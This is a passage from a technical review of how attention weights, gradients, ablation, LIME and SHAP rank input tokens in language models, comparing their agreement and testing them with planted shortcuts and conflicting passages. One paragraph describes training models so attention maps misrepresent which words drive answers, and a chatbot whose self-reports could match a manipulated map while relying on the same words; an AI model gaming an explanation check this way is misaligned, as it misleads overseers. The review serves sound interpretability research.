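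The disagreement is partly about what kind of explanation is wanted. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that more than one explanation can be plausible, so the alternative weights are not a problem for someone who only wants a plausible explanation. They accept that the alternatives matter to someone who wants to know how the model as a whole connects inputs and outputs. Bibal and colleagues separate explanations of single decisions from explanations of a model's general behaviour. Studies of BERT and GPT-2 have found heads that consistently follow particular grammatical relations or parts of speech. This is evidence of what those heads do in general, but a head with a clear grammatical role may not have affected a given answer.

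In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that the debate had overlooked an easier solution, which was to use gradients, relevance propagation or ablation. The goal in most of the papers was to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. These methods were designed for that purpose, and unlike attention weights they account for the whole computation from input to output. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves as the explanation.

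They also reject convenience as a reason to use attention, because a developer can compute a gradient with one line of code and one extra backward pass. They do not recommend a particular alternative. They think attention is still worth studying for its role in the network, and that it may be a useful explanation for other users with other aims. In one study they cite, people finished a task faster when helped by attention that researchers had trained to match human judgements.

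### Which conclusions need a correct reference

Jain and Wallace's correlations show that attention ranks words differently from gradients and leave-one-out, but concluding that attention is wrong requires trusting those two methods. Although Jain and Wallace say they do not treat either as ground truth, they argue that weak agreement with more than one established measure should worry anyone who relies on attention.

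The two measures are not very independent, though. Both score a word by how the output responds to a change in it, so both can give a low score to a word that the model used but did not need. In the earlier example of the parish history, leave-one-out gives both copies of the author's name a score of 0, and gradients may give them scores close to 0. If a head copied the name from one of the sentences, the attention weights would correctly indicate where the name came from but disagree with both measures.

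The experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights depend on a different assumption, since they don't use gradients or leave-one-out as a standard. They require that attention weights explain an output only if other weights would have changed it. This is reasonable for asking what the output depended on, but not for asking where a head took its content from in a particular run.

Serrano and Smith's removal test also does not depend on gradients being reliable. They used gradients only to suggest an order of removal, which they then tested by removing the weights. If any order, even a lucky guess, changes the decision after fewer removals than the attention ranking does, then the attention ranking did not put the smallest decisive set first. The test assumes that importance means the ability to change the decision. In a two-way choice, it would give no importance to a sentence whose removal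 lowered the probability of the chosen answer from 0.99 to 0.6, because the decision would stay the same.

The pronoun experiment requires the fewest assumptions about measurement, because the researchers knew from how they built the data which words the model needed. They knew this only for the task as a whole. A biography may contain other signs of gender, so the experiment cannot establish that the model used the pronoun in every case.

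Bastings and Filippova recommend measuring a word's relevance with methods designed for that purpose rather than with attention. Their recommendation depends heavily on how good those methods are, since a method designed to measure relevance may still measure it badly. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that ablation creates unfamiliar inputs, that some gradient methods have proved unreliable, and that a list of scores for single words is an explanation only in a very narrow sense. Their case against using attention for this purpose is stronger than their case for any replacement.

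### From 2019 classifiers to current models

These correlations should not be assumed to hold for other models. The tau of 0.37 is for a BiLSTM that classifies film reviews, and it can't be used to predict how closely one of a chatbot's many attention maps would match that chatbot's gradients. Bibal and colleagues found few studies of models with several attention heads, and called for more work on how these models differ from those with one.

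In some respects, the early classifiers were a favourable case for using attention as explanation. They had only one attention map, so researchers didn't have to choose a head or layer. Every word had to pass through the attention layer to reach the output, and only one final layer came after it.

In BiLSTMs, the mixing of information across tokens seems to have caused much of the disagreement between attention and the other measures. Brunner and colleagues found that this mixing also occurs in BERT, a transformer. The averaging encoder, where attention agreed much better with the other measures, is therefore a poor model of any transformer layer after the first.

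The early experiments also made attention look worse than it might now, because sentiment classifiers could often work with equal attention weights. A transformer needs attention to move any information between positions. Even in the older translation models that Pruthi and colleagues trained, equal weights lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 18.5. Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about tasks that do not need attention therefore hardly applies to chatbots. The weights matter more in these models, but that doesn't mean they correctly rank words by how much the model used them.

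A choice between two classes also leaves the weights unusually free to vary. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that randomly shuffling the weights had much more effect in the CNN question-answering task, where the output was more open-ended. A chatbot assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, which restricts the weights further. Brunner and colleagues proved that some freedom remains in long texts even if a head's entire output has to stay the same.

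The larger output also makes Serrano and Smith's test harder to apply. They warn that in language modelling almost any disturbance might change the chosen word, so a changed decision would be weak evidence of importance. A version for chatbots would need a finer measure, such as the change in the answer's log probability, or a check on whether the answer still means the same thing.

Pruthi and colleagues' result transfers most directly, because BERT is a transformer and the penalty needs only access to the attention weights during training. They also reduced the attention weight on the correct source words in translation from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for self-reports that matched its attention map, the match could therefore improve because the map had changed, while the answers still depended on the same words.

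## How far the rankings diverge and why

The 2019 correlations came mostly from recurrent networks. They left open whether transformers would give similar results, and whether newer methods would agree with one another any better than they agree with attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues examined both questions in *Order in the Court* (2021) and published a fuller version as *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

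### Agreement in a small transformer

Their transformer was DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 67 million parameters. They scored its tokens by attention rollout. For comparison, they used raw attention weights from a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's. They compared attention with integrated gradients and four other methods:

- LIME masks random sets of words many times and fits a linear model to the outputs, much as ContextCite does with sentences.
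- DeepLIFT compares the numbers inside the network with their values on a baseline input and passes the differences back to the tokens.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values. Grad-SHAP does it with integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT.

The models classified the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) and whole film reviews (IMDb), predicted whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MNLI), and identified duplicate questions from Quora. Neely and colleagues trained each model three times and ranked every token in 500 test texts per dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest average Kendall's tau across the five datasets.

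| Methods compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13–0.27 | 0.04–0.22 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.05–0.19 | 0.01–0.26 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.13–0.25 | 0.09–0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.25–0.87 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.65–0.97 |
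| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.22–0.81 |

In the 2021 version, attention on the BiLSTM agreed with the other methods less than they agreed with one another. Its average tau with them was 0.18, while theirs with one another was 0.35, excluding pairs built on the same algorithm. On DistilBERT, attention averaged 0.16 with the other methods, and they averaged only 0.09 with one another, so two of them put about 55% of token pairs in the same order. If disagreement with the established methods were a reason to reject attention, it would also be a reason to reject those methods.

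Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that some tasks do not need attention doesn't explain the low agreement. Fixing DistilBERT's attention weights at equal values lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 0.779 to 0.599, so the weights mattered there. Rollout agreed with the other methods a little better on MNLI than on most datasets, but tau still never rose above 0.27. Agreement also varied a lot between sentences. Tau between attention and integrated gradients on SST-2 averaged 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the two rankings were negatively correlated on many sentences.

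### Why agreement is a poor test of correctness

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with other methods. They base this partly on the table above, but they also question whether a single correct ranking exists. A list of token scores summarizes a complicated computation, and several quite different lists might each describe part of it accurately.

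According to the 2021 paper, if only one ranking is correct, low agreement means that at most one of the disagreeing methods can be right, because two rankings close to the correct one would also be close to each other. If many rankings are correct, low agreement shows very little.

High agreement is harder to interpret. Neely and colleagues think methods with mostly unrelated algorithms are unlikely to make the same mistakes, at least if most possible rankings are wrong. But many of these methods are related. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP have the highest tau in the table because one is built on the other. A developer can also train a model for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something to control during training. This may make the model easier to explain, but the agreement is then no longer independent evidence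 that the explanations are right.

The 2022 paper's proposed replacement is less convincing. It suggests trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the use in question. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### How many top tokens to compare

One sentence in the 2022 paper had an average tau of 0.01 across all methods, although nearly every method highlighted the word "technically". Most of the pairs that tau counts involve words that no method ranks highly, so agreement at the top of the ranking may matter more for a self-report.

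For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-one said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Most looked at the top five to ten features. They counted it as a disagreement if the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

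Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into several measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both rankings. If gradients rank the words "Darwin", "published", "1859" and leave-one-out ranks them "published", "1859", "Darwin", feature agreement for the top three is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

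One study compared the 11 words that different methods ranked highest, a quarter of the average text's length, for an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic. Rank agreement, the share of those words that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement, the share that both methods included in any position, was higher, reaching 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input. The study did not include attention.

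Two random rankings of n words share k/n of their top k words on average, so the feature agreement expected by chance here is about 0.25. They have the same word at a given position with probability 1/n, or about 0.02. A rank agreement of 0.1 is low, but still several times what random rankings would give.

Because chance agreement rises with k, so does measured agreement. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, studied this on DistilBERT, using pairs of sentences with 21 tokens on average. Their measure for two methods works out as

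agreement at k = k ÷ number of different tokens in the two top-k lists

If two top-four lists share two tokens, they contain six different tokens between them, and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. Two lists with nothing in common score 0.5, so a score slightly above 0.5 means little overlap. For most pairs of methods, agreement rose as k increased. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, especially for small k.

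A fixed k can also cut a ranking at an arbitrary place. If the fourth and fifth tokens have almost the same score, a top-four list keeps one and drops the other. Kamp and colleagues instead keep every token that scores above the text's average and higher than both of its neighbours. This rule selected an average of 7.3 tokens per text for integrated gradients and 4.5 for SHAP, while human annotators marked about 4. For gradient times input, it raised agreement by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, but by only 0.02 compared with a k of 4, and not at all compared with a k above 5. A sensible fixed k therefore achieves most of the benefit, and the methods still disagree under either approach.

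Text length also complicates comparisons between datasets. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared methods on models that summarise news. Agreement between attention and DeepLIFT peaked at 0.75 on one dataset, but only at 0.6 on another with longer articles. The paper attributes the drop to the greater complexity of long documents. Part of the drop could also be due to less overlap by chance, because the top 11 tokens are a smaller share of a longer text.

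### Evidence from newer language models

DistilBERT is far smaller than the models behind modern chatbots, and few studies seem to report direct correlations between attention, gradients and ablation for current models. In recent work, researchers more often alter the text and test which ranking best predicts the result.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) ran such tests on models including Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-70B. Integrated gradients and attention-based scores often did badly, sometimes scoring below zero. The paper's own method came first in every comparison, but its developers also chose the tests, so the result should be treated with some caution.

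A less faithful ranking can still be useful. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model had failed a realistic task, and altered the tokens to which each method attributed the failure. This led to a fix in every case for both versions of relevance propagation and in 96.7% of cases for the plain gradient, although the gradient's scores were less concentrated. If changing any one of several tokens can fix an answer, methods that rank those tokens differently may all lead to a fix.

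*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared each measure across models. It scored the tokens of 100 documents in 16 models from six families, by the attention each token received and by its influence, estimated from gradients. The average Spearman correlation between a model's scores and the consensus of the other models was 0.86 for attention, 0.77 for gradient length and 0.66 for gradient times input. Scores from different documents correlated at about 0.03.

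Random noise would not recur in 16 models, so these measurements reflect something stable about each text. Noise is therefore less likely to be the main reason that attention and gradients disagree. The recurrence doesn't show that either measure is correct, because a shared bias would recur too. For example, if all 16 models used the same kinds of tokens as attention sinks, their attention scores would agree for that reason alone.

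Two other recent results concern a network's internal features rather than its input tokens. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that several methods' rankings of GPT-2's internal features agreed much better with one another than with the measured effects of changing those features. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement between scores and measured effects in Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained a small module to edit the residual stream at every position so that the model would behave as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. They then scored each edit with integrated gradients and ablated it.

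For each response, they tested the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones. The median Spearman correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Mixing the highest-scoring edits with random ones probably raised these figures, because large differences are easier to rank than small ones. The size of an edit alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. Still, the design removed several usual causes of disagreement, because both measurements used the same output and units and compared an edit with no edit.

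### Four rankings of four tokens

Even with no noise and no mistakes, the measurements can disagree. Suppose a single attention head adds to the logit for "Charles" according to

output = sum over tokens of weight × g(x)

Here x is a number that represents a token's embedding, and g(x) is how much the token's value vector would raise the logit at full attention weight. The text consists of an attention sink, S, which has no useful content, and three ordinary words, A, B and C. The attention weights stay fixed for both the gradient and zeroing.

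| Token | Weight | g(x) | Slope of g | Gradient | Change if its value is zeroed | Change if it is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.95 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

The output is 0 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.95. S ranks first by attention because the head gives it half the weight, but its value is zero, so it adds nothing to the output.

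The gradient is each token's weight times its slope. C ranks first because its contribution would change fastest if its embedding moved slightly. B supplies most of the output but has a gradient of zero because its contribution has levelled off at 4, which is the saturation problem described earlier.

Value zeroing sets a token's value to zero, which removes its content but leaves the attention weights unchanged. This ranks B first, with a drop of 0.60. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares value zeroing with raw attention and several gradient methods on two real models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

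Deleting a token also removes its share of the weight, and softmax divides that share among the remaining tokens. Without S, the other three weights double, and the output rises from 0.95 to 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.90. Without B, the output falls to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 0.41. Deletion ranks S first, B second, C third and A last by size of effect.

Two kinds of ablation therefore give opposite results for S. Zeroing its value has no effect on the output, which shows that S supplied no content. Deleting S has a large effect, because S had been keeping the other attention weights small. A report that "ablating S" had a large effect, or none, is incomplete unless it states which kind of ablation was used.

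Raw attention and value zeroing have a tau of −0.33 here. They put the pairs A–C and B–C in the same order and the other four pairs in opposite orders. Leaving S out raises tau to +0.33, with no change to the model or to either measurement. A single token matters less in longer texts because it is part of only 2/n of the pairs in a text of n tokens. Its placement can move tau by at most 4/n, or 0.1 in a text of 40 tokens. Several special tokens and punctuation marks together could move it more. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) inspected visualisations of token scores for DistilBERT and found that rollout often emphasised BERT's special start token, punctuation and common words, while integrated gradients picked out words like "wonderful". The study reports no correlations, but it suggests that such tokens may explain part of the low agreement that Neely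 and colleagues found.

Agreement also depends on whether the ranking takes account of sign. Ranking tokens by size of effect, regardless of sign, gives a tau of −0.33 between value zeroing and deletion. If tokens are instead ranked by how much the output falls, tau rises to +0.67, because deleting S raises the output and so puts S at the bottom of the deletion ranking.

Including value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, would correct the error that attention weights give for S. *Contribution Weights* (2026) tests a measure of this kind. The researchers removed the value vectors that each measure ranked lowest and recorded how much worse the model predicted solutions to school maths problems. Their measure beat raw attention weights on every model and dataset and at every removal rate. However, a test that removes value vectors favours a measure that includes them. The result supports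 using such a measure to predict the effect of value zeroing, but a test that deleted tokens might have ranked sinks much higher.

### When integrated gradients match ablation

In the four-token example, integrated gradients from a baseline where g is 0 give exactly the same scores as value zeroing. The weights are fixed, and each token's part of the output depends only on its own embedding. Averaging the gradients along the path therefore recovers the whole change in that part:

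score = weight × (g at the real input − g at the baseline) = weight × g(x)

The scores are 0, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.15.

The match depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a padding token for which g is 0.5, the scores become −0.25 for S, 0.075 for A, 0.525 for B and 0.10 for C, so C now ranks above A. These scores match a different ablation, which replaces a token with padding and leaves the weights unchanged.

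The match also depends on the tokens not interacting. Suppose the model adds a term, 0.2 × g(A) × g(B), when A and B appear together. This term is 0.64, which raises the output to 1.59. Zeroing either token's value removes the term as well, so the output drops by 0.84 for A, 1.24 for B and 0.15 for C. The drops sum to 2.23, more than the whole output, because those for A and B both include the added term.

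Integrated gradients must divide the bonus, since their scores have to add up to 1.59. The split depends on the path. If B's contribution reaches 4 before A's begins to rise, A gets all of the bonus, because the bonus appears only as A rises. The scores are then 0.84 for A and 0.60 for B, so integrated gradients rank A first, while value zeroing ranks B first from the same output and baseline.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's study of GPT-2's internal features shows the same effect in a real model. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP gave identical scores with a linear classifier, where features cannot interact and every slope is constant. The rankings differed only when the classifier was a small neural network.

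In a transformer, tokens interact in every layer. This may be why integrated gradients, which match ablation perfectly in the simple example, had almost no correlation with leave-one-out when You and colleagues tested them on BERT. Scores for pairs of tokens would describe interactions, including redundancy, better than scores for single tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model that depends on the match between a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence. Neither occurrence is important without the other.

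### Different questions, different settings and plain errors

When two measurements rank the words of a passage differently, they may be measuring different things. The four rankings in the example are all correct. A head gave S half its weight, the output is most sensitive to token C, and B supplied the most content. Better software or more computing power would not make these rankings agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they share, among other things, a baseline and a way of altering the input; otherwise, disagreement is to be expected.

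Two researchers asking the same question can also choose different settings. To estimate what the output would have been without a word, one might delete the word and the other replace it with padding. They might also differ on whether to score the logit of "Charles" or its probability, and whether to include the special tokens. The units scored can matter as much as the method. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, another way of estimating Shapley values, when both scored whole regions of the image. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The two pairs also used different methods, so the units may not explain the whole gap.

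The remaining possibility is that a method estimates its intended quantity badly, because it uses too few samples or too rough an approximation, or because of a bug. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are a likely example. Both are meant to estimate Shapley values, yet the tau between their rankings on DistilBERT was only 0.04 to 0.18. If they used the same baseline, at least one of them must have been a poor approximation.

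Sampling error probably affected LIME's rankings. Neely and colleagues used 250 LIME samples per text in their 2021 study and 1,000 in 2022. For the BiLSTM on IMDb reviews, the tau between LIME and integrated gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65, while the tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT stayed at 0.73. The extra samples may not be the only reason for the change, because the researchers also switched LIME software, and on SST-2 the tau between LIME and integrated gradients fell from 0.62 to 0.50. Still, anyone relying on the 2021 figures would have greatly overestimated how much the two methods disagree on IMDb reviews.

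Repeating a measurement shows how much random error it contains. If a method's scores correlate at only 0.5 with its own scores from a fresh set of samples, they can hardly correlate above about 0.7 with anything else, even a perfect measurement of the same quantity. The repetition has to use the same model, because even slightly different models may rely on different words. In "very good", one model might use "very" more and another "good". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of DistilBERT with small random changes to their attention layers and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 between the copies' attention rankings. That could reflect an unstable measurement, real differences between the copies, or both.

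The easiest way to diagnose a disagreement between two methods is to check for error first, by repeating each measurement with more samples or more steps along the path. The next step is to remove differences in settings by giving both methods the same output, units and baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends starting with the output and the units, which are the easiest to check. Any remaining disagreement comes from the methods measuring different quantities, and the researcher has to decide which of those quantities the self-report was about.

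Few published correlations show how much of the disagreement between methods comes from error and how much from measuring different things. Neely and colleagues compared rollout with methods that score changes in the output, so some of the disagreement they found was bound to come from measuring different things. Their results on Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP suggest that error also contributed. The average tau of 0.16 between attention and the other methods cannot separate the two.

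## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Low agreement between two rankings does not show which of them is wrong. To score one ranking by itself, researchers usually remove the words it puts at the top and see what happens to the model's output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores of this kind, which researchers still use:

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the top words)

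sufficiency = f(full text) − f(top words alone)

Here f is the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose it is 0.9 for the full text, 0.3 without the top words and 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. When a method scores every token, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

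### Judging ablation by ablation

Both scores are ablations, so they tend to favour methods that remove words. If the test removes a single word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score, so no ranking can beat leave-one-out's. If the test removes several words, leave-one-out can lose because words can carry redundant information, but a method fitted to the effects of removal still has an advantage.

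DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME, which fits its scores to the effects of masking words. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of seven datasets. On a fact-checking dataset, its comprehensiveness was 0.212, against 0.059 for gradients and 0.037 for attention. LIME may have been the most faithful of the three, or it may only have been the best at predicting what the test measures. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that their scores are the best possible, and they call measuring faithfulness an open question.

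There is no obvious independent standard to use instead. Researchers usually test a method against correct answers supplied by people, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nobody can supply correct answers about what a model used. They also advise against using the correct answers to the model's task, because these bring in assumptions about what the model should have used.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for a known right answer, including human highlights, gradients and changes in probability. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, observe that these led to conflicting recommendations. In their example, a film review, gradient norm ranked the word "eastwood" highest, LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected the model of relying on people's names would not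 know which ranking to believe.

A known-answer test avoids the problem by fixing beforehand which part of the input the model will use. Ferrara relied on the same idea when altering the inside of a model and then asking it whether anything had changed, but the tests below evaluate the measurement, not the model.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on tokens that they had planted in the text. They started with film reviews labelled by sentiment and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They then copied some of these texts, inserted invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" at random positions, and set the labels by one of three rules:

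- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: the same rule applies, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, Bastings and colleagues also put one token of the pair into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model could not rely on that token alone.

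They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts with planted tokens, BERT averaged 99.91% accuracy. A BERT model trained only on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in these texts revealed the label. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first (for the first rule) or in the top two (for the others). The ranges cover three datasets.

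| Method, applied to BERT | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
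| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The first two rows come from the same gradients. The gradient mean averages the gradients for all the entries of a token's embedding, so positive and negative values cancel. A token with gradients of 0.6 and −0.6 has a norm of about 0.85 and a mean of 0. The mean therefore gives poor results because of how it summarises the gradients, not because of the gradients themselves.

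The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. Replacing the mask baseline with padding usually made them much worse, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. LIME found single tokens almost perfectly but did less well with pairs, perhaps because it scores each token independently and the pairs matter only in combination.

Bastings and colleagues found that the best method for BERT was not the best for a BiLSTM. Across the nine combinations of dataset and rule, the gradient norm averaged 0.98 on BERT and 0.61 on the BiLSTM, while gradient times input averaged 0.44 on BERT and 0.82 on the BiLSTM. A method validated on one design may therefore not work on another. They did not test attention or leave-one-out, and each of their results comes from a single training run.

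Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they reviewed, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut. A token that determines the answer by itself is probably also easier to find than one of many words that each contribute a little. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely artificial test settings, which give the researcher more control, but concedes that they may look primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on such data.

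### Making the planted feature necessary

Planting a feature does not guarantee that the model uses it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced a set of images and models for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, counter that a model classifying the background could have ignored the object in front of it, even though the object was also a clue to the label.

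Their solution is to make the original labels unreliable before planting anything. They keep each label with probability r and otherwise flip it, which limits what a two-class model can achieve without the planted feature:

best expected accuracy without the planted feature = max(r, 1 − r)

In one experiment, Zhou, Booth and colleagues labeled beer reviews positive or negative at random, which limited expected accuracy to 50%. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A BiLSTM with one attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

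In a variant of the experiment, only the articles in the first half of each review were informative. The first model gave almost all its attention to those articles, but over eleven runs they received only 15.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. All the models were over 97% accurate, so they relied on the same few words even though their attention maps differed greatly.

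This is stronger evidence against treating attention weights as measures of word importance than the correlations Jain and Wallace reported, because it does not depend on gradients or leave-one-out being correct. The weights could still accurately reflect what the attention layer itself used, because a BiLSTM mixes information across words before that layer.

Leave-one-out might also have done badly on this test, because each review contains several articles that all reveal the same label, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues did not try it on the reviews. They tested LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods on images of birds with random labels, adding an alteration such as a watermark or blurring to one class. SHAP did best, giving the altered area 69% of the attribution on average in tests where that area covered about 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark when it was present,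 but when its absence was the clue, they missed the area where it would have been.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it in any real analysis. The developer trains a model that has to use a known feature, then checks whether the method finds it.

### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use a test that requires no retraining, so it works on models already in use. They choose passages so that the model's answer shows where it came from. For example, if a model answers "Charles Darwin" when asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, but "Alfred Wallace" after reading a passage that names Wallace, the second answer must have come from the passage.

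Sun and colleagues first ask each question without a passage to find out what the model remembers, and keep only questions for which the passage contradicts this. One question asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the remembered answer is "Newport". They test four scenarios:

- Conflicting: one passage puts the club's headquarters in Ankara.
- Irrelevant: one passage is about a wrestling company with headquarters in Santiago.
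- Double-conflicting: one passage says Ankara and another says Calgary.
- Mixed: one passage is irrelevant and the other conflicts with the remembered answer.

They also swap the order of the two passages in the last two scenarios. The questions come from the World Capital, CounterFact, Fakepedia and ConflictQA datasets. Fakepedia's passages are nearly 19 times as long as World Capital's. The five models are GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

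Sun and colleagues compared four ways of scoring tokens. Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a padding token and measures how far the answer's logit falls. Integrated gradients uses padding as the baseline and takes ten steps. The attention method shows the attention weights of the last-layer head that contributes most to the answer.

The fourth method, MechLight, is their own. It also shows the attention weights of a single head, but it can choose the head from any layer. MechLight compares each head's direct effects on the logits of two competing answers:

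head's score = contribution to the logit of the given answer − contribution to the logit of the rival answer

If a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "Ankara" and 0.3 to the logit of "Newport", its score is the difference, 1.7. MechLight picks the head with the highest score and displays where that head attended as the model produced the answer.

### Finding the source and finding the word

Sun and colleagues tested whether the scores reveal that the model used the passage and not its memory. They took the five highest scores in the passage and estimated how much these reduce the uncertainty about the source:

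share of uncertainty removed = 1 − (uncertainty given the scores ÷ original uncertainty)

With one conflicting passage, feature ablation typically removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty, MechLight 16.5%, and integrated gradients and last-layer attention about 9% each. Ablation's results varied the most across models and datasets. All four methods did better with an irrelevant passage, and in that case MechLight did better than ablation.

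When the model had two passages, MechLight's scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one had supplied the answer, and ablation's removed 17.9%. The other two methods again did worse. In Sun and colleagues' results, ablation did slightly better than MechLight when there was one conflicting passage, although they describe MechLight as the best method in every scenario.

The order of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact percentages or the gaps between them. Sun and colleagues estimate the remaining uncertainty for each case from the five other cases with the most similar scores. Five cases often lean towards one source by chance, so if the two sources were equally common, this calculation would appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty even when the scores were meaningless. The roughly 9% for integrated gradients and attention is below that, so the calculation they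 ran may differ from the one they describe. Another of their measures, based on how well a small classifier predicts the source in unseen cases, gave a similar order.

Integrated gradients did much better at finding the answer word within the passage. Sun and colleagues scored each method by the reciprocal of the rank it gave that word, so first place scores 1, second 0.5 and third 0.33. With one conflicting passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for ablation, while last-layer attention averaged 0.147. With two passages, the averages were 0.526 for MechLight, 0.436 for integrated gradients and 0.162 for attention.

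Integrated gradients could often locate "Ankara" but gave little indication of whether the model had answered from the passage. They may still help locate the word when someone already knows that the model used the passage. The conclusion that gradient methods and attention have no value for explaining the use of a passage is therefore too strong, at least for integrated gradients.

### Position and length

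With two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, which was closer to the question, even when the answer came from the earlier one. MechLight and last-layer attention tended to favour the earlier passage. The pattern remained after Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so their content does not explain it.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from the models, the methods or both. A model may respond more strongly to changes near the end of its input, which would raise ablation and gradient scores there. Attention sinks near the start of the text might raise attention-based scores there, although Sun and colleagues do not test this. In either case, a high score for one passage is weak evidence that the model used it unless the researcher also tests the passages in the opposite order.

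All the methods became less accurate as passages grew longer. On ConflictQA, they often failed to rank the answer word among the top ten tokens. Some decline is unavoidable, since a longer passage contains more tokens that can outrank the right one, but users need help most with long passages.

### Known answers against removal scores

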